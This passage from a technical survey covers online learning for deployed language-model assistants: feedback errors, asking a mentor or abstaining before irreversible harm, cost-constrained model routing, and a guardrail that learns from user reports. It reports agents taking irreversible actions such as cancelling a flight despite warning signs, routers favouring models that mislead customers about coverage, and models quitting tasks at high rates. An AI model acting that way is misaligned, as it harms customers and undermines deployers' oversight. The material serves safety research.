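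Customers can also approve of failures they can't see. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested small customer-service models that trained each night on conversations in which the simulated customer seemed satisfied. The customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether their booking or order had changed. In about 80% of the conversations that the system accepted as lessons, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. The software had classified the customers' reactions correctly, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped. Kongsilp suggests also learning from later events such as a returned item or a cancelled booking. The insurer could similarly compare refused claims with what the assistant had told those customers.

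Complaints can also be wrong, particularly about refusals. Peng and colleagues found that some users gave negative feedback when a model correctly refused a sensitive request. They corrected 572 such labels in a dataset of about 186,000 and trained a model to score replies. Without the corrections, the accuracy of the model's smaller version at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, so a few mistaken complaints can be enough to teach the wrong norm. Han and colleagues saw a similar bias against valid refusals, and filtering the data barely reduced it. Most complaints are about something else, however. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were no more common among replies that drew complaints.

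Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) defend user feedback in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. On problems that real users had pointed out, a large model fixed 89% when it saw the feedback and 70% when it didn't, while a small model fixed 53% with it and 26% without it. But another model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest was personal, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Such feedback helps an assistant serve one customer, but it is poor evidence of what the insurer allows.

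Mistaken reports can outnumber genuine ones because acceptable replies are much more common than violations. With a violation rate of 0.1% and a reporting rate of 2%, the insurer receives one genuine report every five months. If one acceptable reply in 2,000 draws a mistaken complaint, it also receives about five mistaken reports a month, or 25 for each genuine one. The guardrail discussed later has to work despite these mistaken reports. A learner that drops a phrase after a single complaint would mostly drop acceptable phrases, and because it no longer sends them, it would get no feedback to correct the mistake.

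## Asking for help or abstaining when harm cannot be undone

Reports and spot checks reach the assistant only after the customer has read the reply. That is too late for someone who cancels a flood policy on the assistant's advice and then loses the house. To prevent such harm, the assistant has to recognise a risky case before it answers, and then ask for help or abstain.

Ordinary regret bounds give little protection here because they assume that no single loss is very large. They usually put each loss between 0 and 1 and show that total regret grows more slowly than the number of conversations, T. A regret of √T over 10,000 conversations is 100, which is good if a loss of 1 is an unhelpful answer but terrible if it is a lost house. Rescaling the losses doesn't help, because the bounds grow in proportion to the largest possible loss. If a lost house counts as 100,000 unhelpful answers,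 a bound of 100 becomes the equivalent of 10 million unhelpful answers.

One early proposal was to let the learner make its worst mistakes in rehearsal, where they do no harm. *Online Learning 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum (an AI alignment research site), describes Jessica Taylor's idea of starting a bandit learner with an exploration phase. The learner may choose catastrophic actions in this phase because they happen in a simulation or because overseers only evaluate them. *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) describes a training loop with an adversary, which earns a reward of 1 for each catastrophe it exposes while the system under training receives −1. The post warns that this approach has serious problems and probably can't work on its own. Like teaching before deployment, rehearsal can also miss rare cases. If a dangerous question comes up once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 rehearsals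 have only about a 10% chance of including it.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the learner ask for help while it is in use. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who is a trusted person or system. If it asks, the mentor shows what it would do, and the learner takes that action. The learner gets no other feedback and never sees how risky an action was.

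The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the probability that action y in situation x avoids catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, so regret is the difference between two products:

R(T) = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

where πᵐ is the mentor's policy. Suppose each of the assistant's 10,000 replies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, while the mentor's risk is one in a million. The mentor would get through the month safely with probability 99% and the assistant with probability 37%, so the regret is 0.62. By the ordinary measure the assistant did very well, with an average loss of about 0.0001. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, and not only the average, to approach zero as T grows.

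The learner needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new cases. The paper assumes "local generalization", meaning that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation x′ is almost as safe as taking the mentor's action for x:

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′).

This suits text better than the smoothness assumption behind SafeOpt, which compared different actions. The similar wording of "we will pay" and "we will not pay" doesn't matter here, because the learner only copies replies that the mentor has chosen. The customers' situations still have to be comparable, and a small difference between them can change the right answer. If a policy excludes homes that have stood empty for more than 30 days, customers whose homes have been empty for 30 and 31 days need different answers, so a good measure of distance would have to place them far apart.

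### Why a few questions are not always enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, the worst-case regret approaches 1 if the learner asks less and less often, so that its number of questions grows more slowly than T. On the hardest problems, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the situations into sections and independently makes one of two actions safe in each. Suppose the insurer's customers bring 100 kinds of case, each corresponding to a section, and the assistant asks about only ten of them in 10,000 conversations. It has to guess in the other 90, and about half its guesses are wrong. With L = 1, each wrong action in this construction adds an average risk of catastrophe of 0.25%. The assistant gives about 4,500 wrong replies, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than one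 in 10,000. Asking once about each kind would have removed the risk. The theorem holds because the number of kinds can grow faster than the number of questions.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too complex. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the policies in a class can produce every combination of two actions. Rules of the form "quote the exclusion if the house has stood empty for more than c days" have a VC dimension of 1, because any such rule that applies to a house empty for 20 days also applies to one empty for 40. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it has no limit.

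For classes with a finite VC dimension, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of questions both approach zero, provided that customers' situations do not bunch too tightly. (A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, removes that condition.) The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. In each round, it does the following:

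1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and updates the weights.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random according to the weights.
3. It finds the nearest stored case in which the mentor took the action that this policy proposes. If that case is too far away, it asks. If not, it takes the action.

The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. With n features, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 conversations, these formulas give a regret of about 0.05 and about 2,150 questions with one feature, and a regret of about 0.64 and about 8,000 questions with ten.

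### When one reply changes what comes next

So far, the mentor and the learner have faced the same situations. But a customer who has cancelled flood cover is worse off in every later conversation, whatever the assistant says then. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by letting each action affect the next situation, including situations from which the learner cannot recover.

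Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. They define regret by comparing the learner's whole history with the one the mentor would have had, so a learner that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1. Under some other definitions, regret depends only on how the learner acts in the situations it reaches, so a learner in Hell does as well as possible, since every action there is equally bad.

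The proof uses three reductions, each turning a method for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. As an example, consider a setting with 10,000 conversations, two actions, one feature between 0 and 1, and L = 1.

1. *From constant to occasional feedback.* Suppose a learner that always sees the mentor's answer makes at most four mistakes. If it sees the answer in a random 10% of rounds, its expected number of mistakes is at most ten times as high, or 40.
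2. *From few mistakes to little risk.* The learner now also asks whenever the nearest relevant case is more than 0.001 away. Each remaining mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, so 40 mistakes add at most 0.04. The extra questions number about 2,000, ignoring constants.
3. *From little risk to high reward.* The learner's expected reward is at most T + 1 times this risk below the mentor's, or about 400 out of a possible 10,000. The algorithm stays the same. Because its mistakes barely change the probabilities of what happens next, its history stays close to the mentor's.

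With the best settings, both regret and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The paper uses "becoming self-sufficient" to mean that the expected number of questions is o(T), so the share of rounds with a question approaches zero even though the total can keep rising. With two features, the formula gives about 2,150 questions in 10,000 conversations and 100,000 in a million, so the share falls from 22% to 10%.

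Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and that, when n is large, these rates are barely better than asking every time. With the 2,048-dimensional embedding that Dragazis and Pacchiano used, the algorithm would ask questions in 99.8% of 10,000 conversations, according to the formula. That share would fall to half only after more than 10^1,200 conversations.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

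Some deployers have no mentor to ask. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that can either follow an existing policy ("commit") or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0 and gives no information. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner knows that the existing policy does some good in one fully familiar case, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that case.

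Their first impossibility theorem concerns learners that are not cautious enough. Any learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if extreme cases are common enough to make the average distance from the familiar case infinite. This includes standard bandit algorithms that begin by trying every action.

Caution doesn't help if every case is very unfamiliar. Suppose all 10,000 customers are at a distance of 10,000 and L = 1. The existing policy might earn 1 every time or lose 9,999 every time. One trial loses 9,999 if the policy is harmful, and never trying forgoes 10,000 if it is good. Liaw and Plaut's second theorem shows that no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T in this situation.

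Between these extremes, their algorithm defines a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar case and abstains everywhere else. It divides the region into small boxes and commits in each box until the average reward, plus a margin for error, falls below zero. The learner is still optimistic inside the region, but the amount it can lose on each mistake there is limited. For 10,000 rounds and L = 1, it can lose about 9 on a single mistake. With two features and a noise level of 1, it would commit about 23 times before stopping in a box where it loses 2 on average.

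Apart from constants, the regret is at most of the order of

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T).

The last term is the loss from abstaining in unfamiliar cases. For any fixed population of customers, the whole bound grows more slowly than T, but at 10,000 conversations and two features the first term alone is about 780,000. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable at every time horizon. The trusted region grows with T, so with L = 1 the learner would start risking losses of 20 once it planned for about 485 million rounds, even though a lost house would be no more acceptable to an insurer with that much traffic.

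### Which conversations would go to a person

At the insurer, a familiar case might be a cracked phone screen under a standard policy, which the assistant would handle itself. It would refer a customer to a compliance officer the first time someone asked whether to keep a separate flood policy, or asked about a burst pipe in a house rented to lodgers. With no officer to ask, an assistant using Liaw and Plaut's method would decline to advise on either.

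Suppose 100 common kinds of case make up 90% of conversations and 2,000 rare kinds make up the rest, with each kind equally frequent within its group. If the assistant asks once about each kind, it asks roughly 890 questions in the first month, 480 in the second, 65 in the sixth and three in the twelfth. A new product or a storm would raise the number again. The officer must also answer the random questions that the proof requires in familiar cases. With two features and a one-year horizon, the 2025 algorithm asks these at a constant rate of about 14%, or 1,400 a month.

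Fewer questions don't always mean less work for staff. If the officer responds to a kind of case with "I'll handle this myself", the assistant learns to pass every such case to the officer. The theory counts each handoff as an ordinary action, not a question.

The insurer need not leave every handover to a learner. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) keeps a running record of clarifications and requests for a person. It can use routing signals to propose a handover, but fixed rules determine whether one happens. An insurer could add a rule that sends any customer who mentions cancelling cover to a person, however familiar the question looks.

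### Recognising an unfamiliar case

The mentor algorithms depend on measuring distances between cases perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. The worst errors occur when an unfamiliar case looks familiar. For example, "Does my home policy cover water damage?" and "Can I drop my flood policy, since my home policy covers water damage?" share most of their words. If the detector missed 5% of the roughly 790 rare kinds that first appear in month one, the assistant would answer about 40 of them without asking for help.

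A language model's own confidence can be a poor substitute for distance. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, measured confidence by having small Qwen models answer each question 20 times and counting how many answers agreed. This worked fairly well for mathematics. On medical exam questions, accuracy barely changed with agreement until all 20 answers matched, and even then the better of two models was right only 79% of the time. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a similar conclusion for a model that can hand over to a stronger one while still reasoning. The extra cost depends on how accurately the model predicts its own success, and confidently wrong predictions do the most damage.

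Telling a model to quit when it is unsure helps. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks. The tasks involved tools such as bank accounts and smart locks, and the user's instructions left out something important. One prompt didn't mention quitting, a second allowed it, and a third required it whenever the model could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Compared with the first prompt, allowing the model to quit raised average safety by 0.17, and requiring it to quit raised average safety by 0.40 while lowering helpfulness by only 0.03.

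The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Safety, no quit option | Safety, required to quit | Share of tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that helpfulness fell only slightly because models mostly quit tasks they would have failed anyway. The experiment used only tasks designed to be risky, so it can't show how often the same instruction would make an assistant abandon a routine question about a phone.

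*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that a model should act in one version and hold back in the other. On average, the 17 models tested acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly in 59.1% of the others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Models were no better at holding back when the task would change something, such as sending money, than when it only asked for information. Some cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 74% of failures where the warning sign appeared only during the task, the model had seen the sign and carried on. An insurer that relied on the model's own judgement would therefore miss many of the cases where holding back matters most.

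### A mentor who is wrong, busy or slow

Plaut and colleagues' guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the compliance officer's advice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each conversation, a learner that matched her perfectly would have zero regret but still a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in 10,000 conversations. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no reliably safe mentor exists, it may be better not to deploy the system.

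The mentor also has to be consistent. The first reduction guarantees few mistakes only if one policy in the class matches every answer the mentor gives. This condition fails if two officers disagree about lodgers, or if one officer changes her mind. Standard methods can then only limit mistakes to about √T, which Plaut and colleagues say is too many for their final result on irreversible dynamics.

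*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, a post on an earlier theory in which a learner delegates to an advisor, explains that the theory's first regret bound assumed an advisor who never loses long-term value. If a catastrophe could strike at any moment, every delay loses value, so such an advisor would already have to know how best to prevent it.

Experts can be too busy to answer immediately. Saketos and colleagues model this delay with a queue. Their algorithm sees the right answer only for questions it passes to an expert, and only after the expert has dealt with them. It assumes the lowest plausible accuracy for the model at each confidence level, so it asks more often while it has little data. A version that used the average accuracy instead sometimes relied on the model too early and then stopped getting the answers that would have corrected it.

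The algorithm asks experts for help less often as the queue of waiting questions grows, which is sensible when errors do little harm. The experiments set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert's review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. With those penalties, the formula for the best policy implies that the system never refers an answer to an expert if it has more than about a 69% chance of being right. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 100, that threshold could rise to 99.7%. But the queue holds only eight questions, and when it is full the system sends the model's answer however risky that is. An insurer using the system to answer questions about flood cover would need a third option when the queue is full, such as declining to answer.

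That option is usually to abstain, which Liaw and Plaut treat as harmless, but abstaining can harm the insurer's customers. People with flooded kitchens are left waiting, and a customer who gets no answer about flood cover may let the policy lapse. If silence leads to serious harm in 0.5% of such cases and the assistant's best answer does so in 0.2%, abstaining is more dangerous. Asking the customer for more details can help, but in live products too many questions drive people away.

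The insurer can make abstaining safer by preparing a holding reply. It could use this reply to tell the customer to turn off the water, give an emergency number and ask them not to cancel any cover until a member of staff calls. Compliance staff can check the wording once, in advance, but someone still has to call the customer before the flood policy comes up for renewal.

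## Choosing a model or action around a frozen language model

The insurer can write and check a holding reply before any customer sees it. It could prepare other behaviours in the same way, such as a cheap model instructed to quote the clause, a stronger model that may also explain it, or a handover to staff. A small learner can then pick one of these behaviours for each conversation while the language models stay frozen, with their weights unchanged. Bandit theory applies most directly here because the learner again has a short list of actions.

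The usual form is routing, where a learner sends each request to one of several models that differ in price and ability. Most developers train routers on data showing how every model would have done, but a router in use receives only the result of the model it chose, as *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) points out. *Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints* (2025) adds a spending limit and treats it as a knapsack problem. Other routers limit how often users may be dissatisfied, which is closer to what a deployer with norms would want.

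### Satisfying 800 customers in 1,000

Anjarlekar and colleagues look for the cheapest way to route T requests while keeping enough users satisfied. If Yₜ is 1 when reply t satisfies the user and 0 when it doesn't, they require

P( Σₜ Yₜ ≥ (1 − ε)T ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the router must satisfy at least 800 of the 1,000 users in at least 95% of runs. This requirement applies to the actual number of satisfied users, not the expected number.

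The router describes each pair of request and model by a list of d features, x. It assumes that the user is satisfied with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)), where θ is a list of unknown weights. This is a weighted sum like CLUCB's, passed through a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. For each request, the router does the following:

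1. It calculates an upper confidence bound on each model's probability of satisfying the user.
2. It picks the model with the lowest value of cost − λ × (upper bound), where λ starts at zero.
3. It observes Y and replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(1 − ε + ρ − Y)), where η is a step size and ρ is a safety buffer.

The number λ, called the satisfaction queue, grows when satisfaction falls behind the target and shrinks when it gets ahead, so it acts as a penalty on dissatisfied users that rises as they accumulate. The router also needs a fallback model that satisfies users at a known rate ν above 1 − ε, whatever the request.

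Suppose the router's estimates are accurate, and the insurer has a cheap model that costs 0.1 per conversation and satisfies 70% of customers, and a fallback that costs 0.6 and satisfies 95%. The cheap model has the better score until λ reaches 2. With η = 0.158 and ρ = 0.047, each dissatisfied customer raises λ by 0.134 and each satisfied one lowers it by 0.024, so λ reaches 2 after about 86 conversations. From then on, the router uses the fallback about 59% of the time, which keeps λ near 2. About 835 of the first 1,000 customers are satisfied.

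The theorem of Anjarlekar and colleagues applies once T is large enough. It guarantees the satisfaction requirement and bounds the extra cost, compared with the best fixed policy that knows θ, by the order of

(d + √log(4/δ)) · √T / (κ · (ν − (1 − ε))),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here κ is the smallest slope of the satisfaction curve over the range of possible sums. The last factor is the fallback's slack. As with Pacchiano and colleagues' safe action, a barely adequate fallback makes learning expensive. For a target of 80%, the bound is 15 times as large with a fallback that satisfies 81% of users as with one that satisfies 95%.

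### A buffer larger than the room available

The buffer in the theorem is ρ = 5√(2 log(4/δ))/√T. With δ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, it is about 0.47, which raises the target from 80% to 127%. The queue would then grow even if every customer were satisfied, and the router would soon ignore cost.

The buffered target falls below 100% only after about 5,500 requests, and below the rate of a 95% fallback after about 9,700, which the insurer would reach near the end of its first month. One step of the proof also requires the buffer to be at most half the fallback's slack, which takes about 39,000 requests. Another step allows for requests on which the router's estimates are poor. With eight features and the unspecified constants set to 1, that allowance remains too large until about 2 × 10¹⁷ requests. The method may work long before then, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

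The experiments used much smaller buffers. According to the paper's appendix, the buffer was 0.15 for runs of 100 requests and shrank in proportion to 1/√T, which makes it about 0.047 at 1,000 requests, a tenth of the theoretical value. This size seems sensible because, by the paper's formula, even a fixed policy that knew θ would need an average satisfaction about 0.021 above the target to meet the requirement 95% of the time.

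Anjarlekar and colleagues also multiplied the theoretical confidence radius by 0.005. The full radius would have been too wide to be useful at this scale. If the unspecified constants are again 1, the margin on a model's satisfaction probability would still be 0.86 after the model had answered the same question 1,000 times. The reduced radius covered 83.4% of the observed errors, but the proof requires a radius that covers all of them with high probability. The tests therefore support a hand-tuned version of the algorithm rather than the version that was proved.

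In the main test, the researchers replayed 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 requests for several values of ε, with δ = 0.05. Their router met the satisfaction target in close to 95% of runs, as required. An unconstrained router and one that controlled only expected satisfaction both fell short. A third, modelled on a system called SLARouter, cost more, which Anjarlekar and colleagues say is because it ignored the content of each request. The real SLARouter does use that content, so the test compared against a weaker version.

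They also tested the algorithm with parts removed, at ε = 0.2. The full router met the target in almost every run, while the versions without the queue or without the buffer almost never did. Without the queue, λ stays at zero and the router always picks the cheapest model. Without the buffer, the number of satisfied users at the end is about (1 − ε)T − λ/η. This is below the target whenever λ is positive, and λ has to be positive for the router to use any other model. In the insurer's example, a router without a buffer would satisfy about 787 of 1,000 customers, 13 short of the target.

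A test with real language models used five models and 100 queries from WildBench, a collection of user requests. Another model scored each answer for correctness, relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and safety, and the researchers applied a fixed θ to these scores to simulate whether a user was satisfied. As intended, the router used the cheapest model, Qwen3.8-27B, more often when the target was looser, and relied more on stronger models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash when it was stricter. But the simulated users followed the logistic formula exactly, so the test can't show whether real users do. If the router also used the six scores as its features, in deployment it would have to generate and grade all five answers before choosing one, which would cancel the savings.

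### How well anyone knows the fallback

The guarantee depends on the fallback's rate ν, which someone has to measure. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, studied how often a router that passes an audit later fails. They set limits on the error rate and the share of unanswered requests, audited a list of routers on one part of the data, and deployed the cheapest router that passed. On new requests, 32% of these deployments broke a limit, by about 3 percentage points on average.

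Chance explains much of this. Suppose ten models each satisfy 78% of customers and the insurer tests each on 100 conversations. Each model has about a 36% chance of scoring at least 80%, so at least one will almost certainly pass. A buyer who then takes the cheapest model that passed is choosing among models that passed by luck.

Requiring routers to pass by a margin greatly reduces failures. When Hu and colleagues set the margin at 5 percentage points or more and favoured routers that passed by more, failures fell to about 7% of deployments. With a 10-point margin, they fell to about 2%. Combining a 5-point margin with confidence bounds reduced them to 0.7% and deployed a router in 86% of cases, although the chosen routers cost more to run.

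An insurer could apply the same margins to its fallback, but the rate also has to stay constant. If the fallback is a handover to staff, customers may be happy with it in an ordinary week but angry after a storm, when a call back takes four days. Anjarlekar and colleagues leave fallbacks of varying or uncertain quality to future work.

### When most customers give no rating

Anjarlekar and colleagues assume that the router learns Y after every reply. *Cost-Optimal LLM Routing with Limited User Feedback under User Satisfaction Guarantees* (Woisetschläger, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption in the real SLARouter, which keeps a similar queue. When a user gives no rating, SLARouter updates the queue with its own prediction of whether that user was satisfied.

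The router trains the predictor only on ratings of randomly chosen models. The chance of a random choice falls as c/t^(1/4), where t is the number of requests so far. With c = 0.1, as in the experiments, the router makes about 133 random choices in 10,000 conversations. If 2% of customers rate the reply, the predictor gets fewer than three ratings to train on in the insurer's first month.

The proof assumes that each user gives feedback with the same probability φ, whatever the reply. Even then, an error remains that more data can't remove. In the long run, satisfaction can fall below the target by up to

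(1 − φ) · β · F,

where F is the lowest loss the predictor can achieve and β is a constant no larger than the number of models. The product βF is an upper limit on the average gap between the prediction and the yes-or-no outcome, and the proof requires it to be less than one third. That rules out a good deal of ordinary uncertainty. If 70% of customers with the same question are satisfied, a perfectly calibrated prediction of 0.7 still misses the outcome by 0.42 on average. In practice these misses would mostly cancel out in the queue, so the formula is too pessimistic for a calibrated predictor.

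Biased feedback is more serious because its errors don't cancel out. Suppose a model satisfies 90% of customers, but only 1% of satisfied customers leave a rating, compared with 10% of dissatisfied ones. Fewer than half of the ratings are then positive, so the predictor badly underestimates the model and the router spends money on better ones. If customers instead praise promises of coverage, the predictor learns to predict high satisfaction for the model that makes those promises. Woisetschläger and colleagues leave bursts of feedback and a bias towards negative ratings to future work.

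The SLARouter experiments used four Qwen models and 11 benchmarks, counted a correct answer as a satisfied user, and revealed the outcome for 20% of requests. SLARouter met its target on all 11 benchmarks. Its predecessor, *MESS+* (Woisetschläger et al., 2025), is designed to receive feedback on every request and met the target on only five. Two other routers also met their targets after being tuned for each benchmark, but they used 1.25 and 2.2 times as much energy as SLARouter, including training energy.

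A language model can also judge answers in place of missing users. GPT-5.4's judgments matched the true outcome for 94.4% of answers in a planning benchmark and 87.9% in a graduate-level science benchmark. With its reasoning switched off, they matched for 68% and 62%. A judge can work out the right answers to those benchmark questions. But whether "claims like yours usually go through" is acceptable depends on a ruling that the insurer's compliance staff haven't made, and even a more capable judge can't infer that ruling from the sentence.

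### Choosing tools, styles and trained versions

The same approach can control what an agent does next. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, work with agents that alternate between written reasoning and calls to tools. Just before the agent names a tool, the frozen model holds a list of numbers u, its hidden state, which summarises the task so far. The model's last layer scores each tool by a weighted sum of those numbers, as a linear bandit would. OLIVIA replaces the fixed weights with ones that it updates after each step, starting from the model's own representation of the tool's name. It picks the tool with the highest

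θₐ·u + α√(uᵀAₐ⁻¹u),

where θₐ holds the learned weights for tool a and Aₐ records the situations in which the agent has used it. The second term is an exploration bonus for tools that the agent has seldom used in similar situations.

On four tool-use benchmarks, OLIVIA's accuracy rose as it worked through the tasks, while the accuracy of agents with fixed prompts stayed flat. OLIVIA also learned faster and reached a higher final accuracy than a method that adapts the prompt. But the feedback was unusually good, because it showed after every step whether the chosen tool was one of the right ones for the task. OLIVIA also needs the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide.

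OLIVIA has no safety constraint. If the insurer's agent can look up a policy, open a claim or approve a payment, the exploration bonus will favour approving a payment because the agent has rarely done it. The insurer would have to remove that tool from the list first.

In FABLE, described in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a learner chooses how an agent treats a particular user, including whether it consults memory, whether it asks questions first and how it phrases the answer. Before each choice, the surrounding system removes every option that permissions or mandatory confirmations rule out. The learner then applies Thompson sampling to the remaining options. Removing forbidden options first matters because a random draw of an option's estimated value can be high enough to outweigh any fixed penalty. Balakrishnan and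 colleagues' weighted sum has the same weakness.

FABLE learns from one score per conversation. To learn more from each score, it assigns features to each component of a choice and to pairs of components, so if a user dislikes being asked questions, the learner can apply this to every option that involves asking. It also starts from preferences the user has stated and revises them if later reactions contradict them.

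Jin and colleagues tested FABLE on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with 18 options. Each learner had 20 tasks to learn from, and the researchers then measured its performance on other tasks with learning turned off. In the table, alignment is how well the length and style of answers matched an assigned preference. Reward combines alignment, task success and the cost of the chosen option.

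| Version | Reward | Alignment | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without FABLE | 0.563 | 0.435 | 0.608 |
| FABLE without stated preferences | 0.569 | 0.553 | 0.583 |
| FABLE without learning in use | 0.635 | 0.693 | 0.625 |
| Full FABLE | 0.640 | 0.717 | 0.625 |

Full FABLE improved alignment by 0.28, but 0.26 of that gain was present before it learned anything during use. Most of the benefit came from asking users what they wanted. The difference in task success was too small to distinguish from chance.

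FABLE's regret bound grows like d^(3/2)√n after n conversations with one user. If each component and each pair has its own feature, d is 29 in this test. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound exceeds n until about 24,000 conversations, far more than one customer is likely to have with an insurer. The bound compares FABLE with the best option on the filtered list, so it holds even if the filter lets through a harmful option. Jin and colleagues state that their theory doesn't cover whether the constraints are valid.

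A learner can also choose among several trained versions of one model. Misra and colleagues use records of how people edited a writing assistant's drafts to train four versions. One imitates the edited text, another learns to prefer the edited text to the draft, and a third learns to avoid drafts that need many changes. The fourth combines the first two methods. Once the assistant is in use, a bandit picks the version with the lowest value of

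average edit cost − α√(log t / N),

where N is the number of times it has used that version in t drafts. In tests with simulated users in two writing domains, this selection did better across a range of settings than training on any single kind of signal. It also adapted when the new users differed from those in the records.

Choosing among four versions takes far less data than training a new one. But if α is 1 and an inferior version's loss is 0.1 higher per draft on a scale from 0 to 1, the bandit can still use that version about 900 times in 10,000 drafts.

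The size of an edit is also a poor measure of harm. The insurer's staff can correct a breach by replacing one word, changing "we will pay" to "we may pay", while removing a wordy but harmless introduction might mean deleting 20 words. A bandit that minimises edit size would therefore choose a version that promises coverage in every draft over one that is long-winded.

### A satisfied customer can have received a breach

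Satisfaction has the same problem as edit size, and the queue can make it worse. Suppose a cheap model only quotes the clause and satisfies 75% of customers. A more expensive one reassures people and satisfies 90%, but misleads 4% of customers about their cover. To reach 80% satisfaction, a router must use the second model in at least a third of conversations, which misleads about 130 customers a month. Whenever satisfaction falls below the target, the queue pushes the router towards the second model. That model also qualifies as the fallback, because the only test for a fallback is how many users it satisfies.

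Customers, deployers and suppliers can want different things from a router. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) analyses a conflict between a supplier, which prefers the model that completes a task most cheaply, and a user, who may value another model more. Neither preference reflects the deployer's norm against promising coverage.

The insurer could redefine Y as 1 when a reply respects the norm and 0 when it doesn't. The mathematics would still apply, but the buffer would shrink too slowly to be practical when breaches must be rare. With a limit of one breach in 1,000 replies, even a fallback that never breaks the norm has a slack of only 0.001. The theorem's buffer fits within that slack after about 219 million conversations, or 1,800 years of the insurer's traffic. The smaller buffer from the experiments fits after 19 years. Someone would also have to judge every reply,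 or the router would have to predict breaches from the few that customers report.

FABLE's division of labour suits the insurer better. Compliance staff decide which options are acceptable, and the learner finds out which of those each customer prefers. A short list of options makes the staff's job feasible. To rule out a breach rate of 0.1%, they must check 3,000 replies from each option and find no breach, so checking four options at a minute per reply takes 200 hours. They would have to repeat the check whenever a supplier updated a model.

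The assumptions behind bandit algorithms are more plausible here than for a learner that chooses among sentences. The actions form a fixed list, and the deployer knows their prices and can test each one before using it with customers. But the learner can't produce a behaviour that isn't on the list. If one model tends to promise coverage on home claims and another on phone claims, a router that receives reports of breaches can learn to send each claim to the safer model. If both models promise coverage to landlords with lodgers, the router can't avoid the promise unless the list includes a handover to staff.

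## A guardrail that learns from user reports

A guardrail is a separate filter that reads a request or a draft reply and allows or refuses it. It can stop a promise of coverage after the model has drafted it, without the insurer having to change the assistant. Developers usually fix a guardrail's definition of harm before release, and a general-purpose one won't reflect how this insurer distinguishes explaining coverage from promising it. LiSA, which Kim and colleagues developed at Google and Seoul National University, uses the mistakes that users report to give a fixed guardrail local rules.

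### From a complaint to a written rule

Each day, LiSA stores users' reports of the guardrail's mistakes, along with the decision each user thinks was right. At the end of the day, a stronger language model reads the new reports and writes up to three general rules in plain language, each recommending "allow" or "refuse". Suppose one customer complains that the insurer's guardrail blocked an explanation of the burst-pipe clause. Another, whose claim failed, reports that it allowed the reply "claims like yours usually go through". The model might write "describing what a clause covers is acceptable" and "do not predict the outcome of a claim".

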